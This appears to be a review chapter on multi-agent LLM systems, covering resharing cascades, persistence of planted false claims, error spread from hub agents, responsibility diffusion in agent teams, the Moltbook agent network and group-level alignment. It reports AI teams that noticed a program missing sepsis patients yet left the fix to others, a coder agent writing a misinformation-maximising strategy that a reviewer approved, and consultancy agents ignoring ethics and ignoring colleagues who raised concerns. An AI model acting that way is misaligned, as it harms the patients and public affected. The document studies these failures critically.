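The networks had 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. In two random networks, agents had an average of two or five contacts. In a third, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had many more, up to 155. Some randomly chosen agents started by sharing one of four political posts. An agent that hadn't shared the post decided whether to do so each time another of its contacts shared it. The prompt described the agent as a social media user trying to maximise engagement and gave the number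 of peers it followed who supported the post. The agent answered yes or no to whether it supported the post "to reshare it", so the experiment doesn't separate sharing from agreement.

The response function $f(m,k)$ is the probability that an agent shares a post when $m$ of its $k$ contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini estimated it from 200 answers for each combination of $m$ and $k$, which took about two million queries per post.

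Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the number and the proportion of its contacts who had shared it, so a threshold model based on only one of them doesn't fit. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, agents shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, they shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30% of them (about 6) had, whereas agents with 152 contacts needed only 8% to 12% (12 to 18).

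The post mattered most to agents with few contacts. The table shows how often agents shared the post after one contact had shared it. The last three columns give the tipping point, which is the percentage of agents that must start with the post for it to reach half the network. The tipping point is calculated from the response function.

| Post | 1 of 2 contacts | 1 of 3 contacts | Random, 2 contacts | Random, 5 contacts | With hubs |
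|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited" | 41% | 20% | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped" | 4% | 2% | above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded" | 69% | 23% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" | 100% | 82% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

On the sparsest network, Watts's sum was 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. A post can spread from a single agent only if its sum is above 1, so none of these posts could have done so. But the gun post's sum was close enough to 1 that the post reached 73% of the network when 1.6% of agents started with it.

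### From one agent's answers to a cascade

An agent that declines may share later, when more of its contacts have. The probability that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have done so is therefore one minus the probability that it declined every time:

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - f(j,k)\bigr)$$

For instance, an agent that would share 10% of the time after one contact, 30% after two and 50% after three has a 69% chance of having shared by the third. Baumann and Starnini used $F(m,k)$ in the same kind of calculation as the four-contact example, averaging over agents with different numbers of contacts. The predictions closely matched the simulations with live models, including the tipping points, although the police post spread slightly earlier than predicted.

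As Baumann and Starnini acknowledge, this match is less impressive than it may seem, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the response function described them completely. The shortcuts that failed are more informative. When they replaced the measured responses with one average curve for all agents, the predicted tipping point on the network with hubs was 1% or less for every post, far below the values in the table. The average gave each number of contacts equal weight, so agents with ten or more contacts supplied 94% of it, though they made up only 11% of that network. Weighting each number of contacts by how common it was reduced the error but didn't remove it.

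A response measured in one large group did even worse. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. When they applied it by the share of contacts, every post took over every network from the smallest start. When they applied it by the number of contacts, hardly anything spread. This is a problem for researchers who measure agents in one setting and use the results to predict what happens on a network, as Passaro and colleagues did with conventions.

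The results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one prompt. Baumann and Starnini did not test whether rewording the gun post would change its unusual effect. Agents with memories or different personas would need more than two numbers to describe them. The networks also contained few groups of mutual contacts, which are common in real life, and each agent saw only one post at a time. On Twitter, well-connected users are less likely to share any given message because they receive so many, and agents that had to choose among posts might do the same.

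### False claims that outlast their source

An agent that shares a post may not believe it, so researchers need to test opinion change separately. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 540 false claims, such as that a pop group had added a member who doesn't exist. In each group of six agents, one promoted the claim and the other five had no instruction to favour it. Over ten rounds, the agents searched a small simulated web, exchanged messages and updated private memories. Those that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which others could find.

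All ten models accepted many more claims in a group than alone. The table shows some of them, averaged over three network layouts.

| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

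Accepting an ordinary claim is not necessarily a mistake. The claims were about things that don't exist, so no genuine page mentioned them, and a person who found an article about a new band member would probably believe it too. But the Qwen models also accepted 82% of the impossible claims, such as those that contradicted a mathematical definition.

Agents accepted claims mostly because of web search, not conversation. Qwen3-8B agents accepted 85% of claims when they could only search and 28% when they could only talk. Acceptance also stayed high when agents that had accepted a claim could not publish. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents trust what they find online than that they persuade one another.

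Yu and colleagues then silenced the promoter from round 5 but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. By round 10, acceptance of both plausible and implausible claims had changed by less than one percentage point. They tested this only on two models with 8 billion parameters. The articles remained searchable, so the agents may have kept finding support for the claims rather than simply keeping their earlier beliefs. Removing the articles but keeping the memories would distinguish between these explanations.

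Corrections reduced agents' acceptance of claims much more than measures in place from the start did. Without any countermeasure, Qwen3-8B agents accepted 84.4% of claims. Adding articles from round 6 onward that refuted the claim lowered this to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every agent lowered it to 27.8%. Of the early measures, a reminder to think independently left acceptance at 79.7%, and labelling the genuine pages as official left it at 83.4%.

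The early measures were general and the late ones named the false claim, so comparing them does not show that late corrections work better. To find the effect of timing, researchers would have to send the same correction at different rounds. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varies the timing and reports that the number of "polluted rounds" rises from 1.0 to 3.9 as the correction is delayed. But this measure counts errors that agents made before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if late corrections worked perfectly.

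### What gets lost along a chain

The claims in these experiments kept their wording because the software showed every agent the same sentence. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when agents rewrite a message. They passed ten short news articles along chains of 30 GPT-4o agents, each of which saw only the previous version. After every rewrite, a checking model tried to answer ten factual questions from the new text. The score is the number of questions the model could no longer answer, averaged over the chain.

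The agents had 21 personas, including a medical expert, a young parent and a left-wing individual. When all 30 agents in a chain shared a persona, neutral news agencies, investigative journalists and experts lost fewer than two answers on average, while young parents lost 5.5. When the personas were mixed, 85.2% of the chains scored above 3, compared with 31% of the single-persona chains. One would expect this if lost facts rarely return, because a careful agent can't restore facts that earlier agents cut.

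Maurya and colleagues' label for scores above 3, "propaganda", is misleading because the score treats a missing date the same as an invented one. Suppose each rewrite independently drops 3% of the remaining facts and changes nothing else. Averaged across 30 successive rewrites, 3.5 out of ten answers would be missing, which is enough for the label. Some personas also had instructions to slant the text. The left-wing persona, for example, had to emphasise inequality and corporate exploitation, so its distortions partly reflect GPT-4o following instructions.

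The scores are also noisy. In some mixed chains, the number of missing answers rose to 5 and later fell to 1 or 0, although the agents never saw the original again. They may have guessed the missing facts, or the checking model may have failed to detect facts that were still there. Losses also varied widely by topic, with mixed chains losing an average of 8.1 answers from an article on technology but only 1.2 from one on education. The experiment shows that losses build up, but with ten articles and one model, it can't reliably predict how quickly they would build up in other settings.

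### Errors from central agents

A hub can pass an error directly to many agents, while an agent at the edge has to convince a hub first. Xie and colleagues tested this in two popular software frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, with one supervising agent connected to all the workers. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and counted the agents that repeated or relied on it. The error reached every agent in both frameworks when it started with the supervisor, but only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started with a worker.

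A supervisor can thus protect a group from its workers' errors but not from the supervisor's own. Other layouts offered less protection. In five of six frameworks, an error planted with the agent that started the work reached every agent, even though some had agents assigned to review the work. The six included frameworks in which agents worked in sequence or all talked to one another. Xie and colleagues describe the spread as a simple contagion, in which each exposure succeeds with a fixed probability. The probabilities they fitted ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, in most cases much higher than the Mistral agents' response to a single contact. An agent at work usually has to build on what it receives, whereas a social media user can ignore a post.

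Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, studied networks that agents had formed by deciding how much to communicate with each other. They then fixed the links and had agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash answer 50 questions over five rounds of messages. They report that errors from central agents spread faster and further than errors from peripheral ones, which often stayed contained. However, they give no figures for this, and their chart compares networks with reliable central agents to networks with unreliable ones, rather than comparing errors from central and peripheral agents. Their result therefore only weakly supports Xie and colleagues' finding.

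Central agents spread accurate information too. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) found that networks of 100 agents gave more truthful answers when the influential agents held the correct documents. But the most reliable agents don't always become central. In Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks, agents told to explain answers generally gained more influence than agents told to verify them, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model.

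### What preference training could change

Preference training could slow the spread of information by making agents more cautious. If people reward answers that admit uncertainty, a trained agent may be less willing to pass on a claim it has heard only once. In a network where every agent has four contacts, Watts's sum is three times the probability that an agent shares a claim after one exposure. Lowering that probability from 40% to 30% reduces the sum from 1.2 to 0.9, which is below 1, so a claim that would have spread from a few agents dies out. Testing agents individually would show only a modest improvement.

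Training could also make agents more willing to correct what they have already passed on, but none of these experiments measured this. Baumann and Starnini's agents could not take back a share, and in Yu and colleagues' main experiments, agents published articles only if they accepted the claim. An agent that told its neighbours it had changed its mind still left its old articles online.

A preference for engaging text could have the opposite effect. People who compare two answers may prefer the more vivid or confident one, and a model trained on their choices may drop qualifications when it rewrites a message. This training may also make a model's falsehoods more convincing. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5 agents accepted 10% of the promoter's claims when it ran on the small Qwen3-8B and 47% when it ran on Claude Opus 5. The smaller of the two tests used only 100 of the claims,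 and agents may simply trust text in their own style, so the result doesn't show that preference training caused the difference.

None of these studies compared a base model with its SFT and preference-trained versions, so they don't show how any stage of training affects the response function, the persistence of false beliefs, the loss of facts along chains or the spread of errors from central agents. Yu and colleagues found large differences between models, but the models also differ in size, data and developer, so the differences can't be attributed to a particular training stage. The closest evidence is Kumarappan and Mujoo's comparison, in which base models conformed too, but those models only answered questions and never had to decide whether to pass information on.

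## Roles, responsibility and norms

A supervising agent's error can spread further than a worker's because of the supervisor's position in the network. Agents running on the same model may also behave differently depending on the job that comes with their position. To study this, researchers borrow four ideas from research on people: roles, social norms, socialization and diffusion of responsibility.

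### Four ideas from research on people

A role is the behavior expected of whoever holds a position. A football team expects its goalkeeper, and any substitute who takes her place, to guard the goal. The anthropologist Ralph Linton distinguished positions from roles in 1936.

In the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif studied how social norms form by asking people in a dark room to estimate how far a point of light had moved. The light was still, but a single light in the dark seems to move. People who made their estimates together settled on a common range, and they kept to it when Sherif later tested them alone.

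Socialization is the process by which people take on the norms of a group. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites a 1966 book by the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann for this idea. The paper defines AI socialization as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction with other agents, beyond any change that would have happened without it.

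Diffusion of responsibility means that people are less likely to act when others could act instead. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard one of the group apparently have a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% reported it before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

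Responsibility for a failure can also be unclear when everyone in an organisation does their job. In her 1996 book on the Challenger launch, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA and its contractor came to treat damage to the shuttle's rocket seals as normal. Nearly everyone followed the organisation's rules, but in 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

The volunteer's dilemma gives a simple model of the bystander experiment. Suppose $n$ agents all see a fault. Any of them can fix it at a cost $c$, and each gains $b$ if somebody does. A lone agent will fix it whenever $b$ is larger than $c$. With several agents, let $s$ be the probability that each one holds back. In the equilibrium where all behave alike, acting and holding back must earn the same:

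$$b - c = b\,(1 - s^{\,n-1})$$

This gives $s = (c/b)^{1/(n-1)}$, and the probability that nobody acts is $s^n = (c/b)^{n/(n-1)}$. If the benefit is ten times the cost, two agents each act 90% of the time, and nobody acts 1% of the time. Eight agents each act 28% of the time, and nobody acts 7% of the time. Naming one agent to deal with faults solves the problem, because the others can leave faults to that agent, which then has the same incentive to act as it would alone.

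### One coder against a team of nine

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether teams of agents lose responsibility in a similar way. In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide from hospital records which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions stated that a missed case would be fatal.

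The safety goal was to treat at least 95% of patients with sepsis, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how far to fall short of each.

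In one setup, a single agent did all the work. In the other, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another. All nine agents ran on the same model, and the researchers typically repeated each setup about 30 times for each of five Claude models.

The teams' programs treated a smaller share of the sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview (the most capable of the five models), 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

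A small gap doesn't mean a team is safe. Sonnet 4.6 scored 18 points higher in a better-organised team than as a single agent, so the single agent must have averaged 82% or less, well short of the 95% goal.

### How the teams lost track of harm

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis patients, and tried to fix it. Agents that noticed the harm but did not fix it sometimes wrote that another agent should fix it, argued that it needed no fixing, or ignored it. Mythos Preview teams tested the program, noticed the harm and fixed it less often than single agents did.

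Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an agent that stays within its assigned task is often doing what its developers want, because an agent that rewrites other agents' work on its own initiative can also cause harm. In these teams, though, no member's task included the safety of the whole program.

The researchers measured how much this mattered by comparing runs in which agents had behaved alike. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 18.4 points after adjusting for whether anyone tested the program, to 16.8 after also adjusting for whether anyone noticed the harm, and to 3.9 after adjusting for attempts to fix it as well. Together, the three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap.

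That is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but it doesn't prove that the three behaviours caused the gap. The experimenters randomised the setups, but not whether the agents tested or fixed anything. The labelling model also received each run's final score before the transcripts. This could have influenced its labels, although it had to support every positive one with a quotation.

The volunteer's dilemma captures only part of the problem, because it assumes that everyone notices the harm. On average, at least one agent noticed the harm in only 27% of the ordinary teams' runs. The dilemma does not apply to the other runs, because no agent knew there was a problem to leave to others.

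### Which remedies worked

As a remedy, the researchers tried three versions of peer review, in which each coder had its own reviewer, coders reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everything. None reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not work either, nor did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

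Other remedies did better. One was a group chat in which all nine agents could discuss the work. In another, the manager wrote a specification of the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the task. A third made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. The table shows how many points each remedy added to the ordinary team's safety score. The first column shows how far ahead the single agent was.

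| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Specification | Safety lead | Lead and specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |

Teams scored reliably within the range of single agents only when they had both the lead and the specification. That range also included a single agent with an extra safety reminder, so the reminder alone can't explain the result. The group chat almost closed the gap for Mythos Preview but slightly lowered the score for Opus 4.6.

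The lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. Testing, noticing and fixing account for 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the specification's. The specification probably made each coder more cautious about its own part. The experiment doesn't show whether the lead's title or its permission to change any file mattered more. The remedies also cost money, because treating more patients uses more of the budget. They moved teams back towards the choice a single agent would have made, but they didn't remove the conflict between the goals.

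### Other tasks reverse the ranking

In a second task, agents built a program that recommended 50 of 90 news articles. The safety goal was to keep misinformation to 5% of the list, and the business goal was to reach five million views. No list of 50 could meet either goal. Only 45 of the articles were genuine, so at least 10% of any list had to be misinformation, and the 50 most popular articles together had only 4.3 million views.

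Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on the news task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company that had tested only this task might have trusted a Mythos Preview team with the sepsis task, where its gap was the largest. Diffusion of responsibility also explains less here, because testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the difference between single agents and teams, and even that could be due to chance. None of the ordinary Mythos Preview teams noticed the misinformation, even though their gap was the smallest.

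A third set of tasks came from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, the study that *Aligning AI Teams* extends. They asked single agents and simulated consultancies for business proposals in ten scenarios based on US enforcement cases over matters such as discriminatory lending. With Opus 4.1, the consultancies' proposals served the business goals better than the single agents' but scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Human raters also judged the consultancies' proposals less ethical.

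Shen and colleagues describe agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, that did not consider ethics and stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns. In a software team, one coder wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a reviewer approved it despite having built a more balanced version itself.

The gap nearly disappeared in the newer Opus 4.5 on the consulting and sepsis tasks but was unchanged on the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini showed no general gap, although GPT-5 Mini had trouble working in a team at all. Srinivasan and colleagues later found large gaps on the sepsis task in models newer than Opus 4.5. Their teams were organised differently, so the two results don't show that the gap returned, but they do show that newer models can still have one.

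### Moltbook, a social network for agents

These teams worked on assigned tasks for minutes or hours. Norms and socialization may need more time and freedom, which is why researchers took an interest in Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026. As on Reddit, agents write posts, comment, vote and join communities. They typically run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at intervals to fetch a checklist from Moltbook and follow it. People set up the agents and can give each one a persona.

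In some ways, activity on Moltbook resembles activity on human platforms. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts from Moltbook's first eight months. A few posts attracted huge discussions while most attracted little, and the rate of new comments fell roughly in proportion to a post's age, as on Twitter. But upvotes increased more slowly with discussion size than they do on Reddit. A discussion twice as large has about twice as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about 1.7 times as many on Moltbook.

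Such regularities are weak evidence of social life. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analyzed Moltbook's first three and a half days and found that short paths linked most agents, as they do on Facebook. But networks with no social exchange can also have this structure. Moltbook looked much less social on more direct measures. About 93.5% of comments got no reply, and 34% of messages were exact copies of others.

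### Norms and rewards, or empty exchange

Whether these agents have norms is more disputed. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for recurring patterns in the posts of 189 communities and found at least one clear pattern in 69% of them. It also studied what happened when posts for creating a digital token flooded the platform, making up 96% of all posts on one day in February. In communities not devoted to such tokens, it found 886 posts discussing the flood, 305 of them complaints. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) similarly reports that risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies enforcing a norm.

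*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found no evidence that agents enforced norms. About 91% of authors never returned to comment on their own posts, and 3.3% of exchanges went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Agents could downvote, but 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes.

Both accounts can be right, because a few hundred complaints show that agents can express disapproval, but not that any agent changed its behaviour in response. Even a written ban on promoting cryptocurrency in Moltbook's main community lowered the share of such posts there only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

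The studies' findings on rewards also conflict. Feng and colleagues report that agents posted more after their most upvoted post, but their data support this only for the most popular agents. Among less popular ones, as few as 35% of posts came after the most upvoted one. The researchers also found that 71% of agents moved further from their stated personas after that post. But agents drifted from their personas over time anyway, and the study had no comparison group to separate this drift from the effect of upvotes.

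Li and colleagues divided each agent's posts into blocks of ten and checked whether each block moved towards the best-rated posts in the previous block and away from the worst-rated. The blocks did so no more than when the researchers shuffled the ratings at random. Agents' posts also did not become more like the ones they had commented on. No group of agents stayed influential from day to day. When the researchers published 45 posts asking for the most influential users or notable posts, only one received a valid recommendation.

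This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and it suggests that little socialization occurred in Moltbook's first two weeks. The measure compares the average content of posts, so it could have missed subtle changes. A community can also develop its own style without socialization if similar agents join it. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) proposes this explanation for differences in language.

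### Human influence on Moltbook

People may be responsible for much of the agents' behaviour on Moltbook. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them. A security flaw also allowed people to post as any agent.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human from autonomous activity by measuring how regularly each account posted. Each account's score is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. An account run by software on a timer should score low, and one where a person prompts an agent now and then should score high. Among accounts with enough posts to score, Li classed the 15.3% below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1 as human-influenced. None of six widely reported episodes, including the founding of a religion, started with a clearly autonomous account.

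The test probably underestimates autonomy. An agent that visits at exactly regular intervals and posts with probability $p$ each time scores $\sqrt{1-p}$, which is below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three quarters of its visits. Moltbook also changed its recommended interval from four hours to 30 minutes during the period studied. An automated agent that followed each schedule for five days and posted on every visit would score about 1.2 and count as human-influenced. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts, including one that typically acted every 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person.

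Human involvement weakens the evidence both for and against norms among the agents. A person may be behind a complaint that looks like norm enforcement, or behind a sudden change of subject after a popular post. Human decisions may also explain why agents interact so little with each other. Four accounts in what appeared to be a bot farm wrote 32% of all comments in Li's data, and Moltbook's checklist did not tell agents to answer replies to their own posts until about March.

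Operators' instructions also make it harder to tell why agents behave as they do. An operator told one agent in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) to avoid controversial positions and to do nothing when in doubt. Feng and colleagues found that agents tended to withdraw from hostile exchanges. The withdrawal could come from a norm of civility, a habit from training, or similar instructions from many operators.

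### Are these norms and roles literal?

The agents in the software teams had roles in a fairly literal sense, since identical copies of a model behaved differently depending on which position the experimenters gave them. But a human role also exists in other people's expectations, and the experiments didn't test whether the other coders expected anything of the safety lead. Researchers could test this by telling the other coders that a particular agent is the lead, without telling that agent. If the others started bringing safety problems to it, the role would be part of how the team works and not just an instruction to one member.

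The term "norm" is harder to justify. A pattern in a community's posts may be a norm, or each agent may just be continuing the kind of text it sees. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) suggests testing whether an expectation changes what agents do independently of the evidence for a claim. The same approach works for norms if researchers vary agents' behavior and their expectations of one another separately.

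Suppose a new agent joins a community where some members start each post with a one-line summary. Its own instructions don't mention summaries. The two explanations predict different behaviour:

| What the newcomer sees | If it copies the text around it | If it follows a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Most posts have a summary, but members say they don't care | Writes summaries | Often leaves them out |
| Few posts have one, but members object when it is missing | Rarely writes summaries | Writes summaries |

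Pure copying doesn't explain the existing evidence very well. In the conformity experiments described earlier, most models followed a majority more often when they expected an evaluation. *NormGym* (2026) reports that agents learned norms mainly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others comply. In one example, a model had seen 173 moves that contradicted its belief about a norm, but revised the belief only after breaking the norm itself. However, an agent that reacts only to its own penalties may be learning from feedback without understanding that others share the expectation. A stronger sign of a norm would be an agent that objected when a third party broke the rule, even though objecting left it worse off.

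Testing for socialization takes one more step, similar to Sherif's. After the agent had spent some weeks in the community, researchers would move it to another community with no rule about summaries, once with its saved memory and once without. If it kept writing summaries only when it had its memory, the first community would have changed that memory and not the model itself. A control agent would read the same posts over the same weeks without taking part, to show whether interaction had any effect beyond exposure to the text.

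## Whether aligned individuals make an aligned group

The models in the sepsis teams protected more patients when a single copy did the whole job than when they worked in teams. Agents that behave well individually therefore don't always behave well as a group, and developers need to know what they can learn from testing agents one at a time.

### What it means for a group to be aligned

Group-level alignment means that the joint outcome of a group, and not only each member's conduct, is what people want. Suppose fifty pharmacies each have an agent that orders stock, and news of a shortage leads every agent to order a little extra. Each order is a sensible precaution, but together the orders empty the warehouse, and some patients go without their medicine.

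Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*. They point out that common tests, such as filters for toxic language, score each agent separately and miss cases where the best choice for each agent makes the overall result worse. They propose "agreement" instead, meaning that agents behave coherently and understand one another. But sellers that collude on a high price may understand one another perfectly, so the definition used here refers to the outcome, including its effects on people outside the group. If those people want different things, testers have to decide whose wishes count.

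### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on individual tests has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each agent passes its safety tests when tested alone.
2. The outcome of a group depends on how its members interact.
3. The tests do not reproduce that interaction.
4. Passing the tests therefore does not guarantee a good group outcome.

The first premise is an assumption, since a group whose members fail when tested individually has a simpler problem. The second premise requires that interaction can turn a good outcome into a bad one, not just change it slightly, and the sepsis results support this. The third premise describes current practice, which developers could change.

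The conclusion is only that good individuals can form a bad group, not that they usually do. To show that groups usually do worse, researchers would need a representative sample of groups and tasks, and nobody has one. Shen and colleagues chose their 12 tasks because business goals conflicted with ethics in them. They claim only that there are realistic cases in which a model that behaves well alone does not continue to do so in an organisation.

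In their comparison of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, teams using the newer model did almost as well as single agents on two of the three kinds of task, so teams aren't bound to do worse. On the news task, single agents and teams both scored about 0.21 higher with the newer model, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gap between them stayed the same. Better training improved the news teams, but it didn't make a single agent's score a more reliable guide to how a team would do.

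### Faithful agents with rival clients

Well-behaved agents can fail as a group in at least three ways. They may serve users whose interests conflict, they may influence one another for the worse, or they may leave no agent responsible for an essential task.

Conflicting interests can cause trouble even if every agent is perfectly loyal to its client. Suppose ten clients each have an agent with a daily computing job to run. A job run on the client's own computer is worth 1 point. A shared server is faster but slows down as more agents use it, so a job there is worth $12 - x$ points when $x$ agents use it. Even if the other nine agents use the server, an agent gets its client 2 points by joining them and only 1 by using the client's computer. Every agent therefore uses the server, and the ten clients get 20 points in total.

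If only $x$ of them used it, the total would be

$$x(12-x) + (10-x)$$

The clients' combined daily payoff reaches its maximum of 40 points with five or six agents on the server. If the agents took turns, each client would average 4 points a day instead of 2. But if only one agent held back, its client's payoff would fall from 2 points to 1 while the other nine clients' payoffs rose from 2 to 3, so a client who wanted a loyal agent would have reason to complain.

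The price of anarchy measures this kind of loss:

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\text{best possible total payoff}}{\text{total payoff in the worst equilibrium}}$$

Here the ratio is 40/20, or 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the agents lose nothing by acting separately. The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* traces the measure to a 1999 paper by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou.

The price of anarchy can be small. When the outcome is a cost, such as travel time, it is the equilibrium cost divided by the lowest possible cost. Suppose drivers choose between two roads, one that always takes an hour and one that takes a number of hours equal to the share of drivers on it. At equilibrium, all drivers take the second road and spend an hour each, whereas an even split would average 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3, which the survey gives as the maximum when travel times rise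 linearly with traffic.

In other games, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. With 100 clients and a server that pays $102 - x$, each client would still get 2 points in equilibrium, but the best total would be 2,650 and the price of anarchy 13.25. *Cities at Play* (2026) gives an example in which everyone crowds into one neighbourhood and the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily high. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) shows that when agents act for clients, the clients' combined loss can be arbitrarily large in a game's only equilibrium, even if all the clients have perfect control over their agents. Giving the agents more similar preferences doesn't rule this out, because they also need to be able to work together.

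Changing the rules can help even when changing the agents does not. Suppose the server's owner charges 5.5 points per job and pays every client 2.75 points, whatever its agent does. Five agents will then use the server, since a sixth would earn less there than on its client's own computer. Clients whose agents use the server end up with 4.25 points and the others with 3.75, so everyone does better than before. This is the kind of remedy Tomašev and colleagues have in mind for market design, the first of their four layers of protection for groups of agents.

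The price of anarchy is a limited test because it assumes that agents reach an equilibrium, which language models often don't. Like a cooperation rate, it also leaves out everyone except the players.

### Scarce resources and learning agents

A realistic worry is that agents sharing a server could request more computing power in total than it can supply, even if each request is reasonable. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies five agents that offer image, text, video, code and voice services from one server, each requesting computing power for its own users.

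*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) examined what makes such overloads more likely. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve between one and six of them. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit when there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it held back when there was not. Otherwise it lost a point.

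The agents ran on very small models of 124 to 410 million parameters, such as GPT-2. Each model read the number of requests in recent rounds and predicted the next number. An agent tended to follow this forecast or do the opposite, depending on its disposition. In some populations the agents adjusted their dispositions by trial and error, and in one they also formed "tribes" of agents with similar dispositions.

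Populations with diverse models and learning overloaded the resource more often than a simple baseline did when it could serve fewer than about half the agents, but almost never overloaded it when it could serve well over half. Johnson attributes this to the agents typically splitting into two opposing blocs of three and one loner. A bloc of three fits within a capacity of four but not within a capacity of two. Forming tribes reduced overloads when the resource was scarce and slightly increased them when it was plentiful.

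The baseline used no language model. Each agent requested the resource at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so average demand matched capacity. With room for only one agent, such random requests would overload the resource about 26% of the time, while the tribal population overloaded it 91.5% of the time. Identical models that learned did worst of all under scarcity, so diversity helped among learning agents. The evidence against learning is stronger than the evidence against diversity, because adding learning to a diverse population made outcomes under scarcity worse. Despite the paper's title, none of these comparisons varied how intelligent the models were.

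A companion study, Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), did compare models of different sizes, by having four agents share a resource that could serve two. Larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for coin flips. But the runs also differed in the agents' prompted personalities and in how much randomness the software added, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge. Personality alone made a large difference, since with three agents and room for one, "optimists" overloaded the resource 89% of the time and "risk-averse" agents 25%. The paper also places 19 of 20 agents from its four-agent, large-model runs in a cluster that seldom contributed to overloads, which is hard to reconcile with the 72.5%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size, although both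 kinds of model did much worse than chance.

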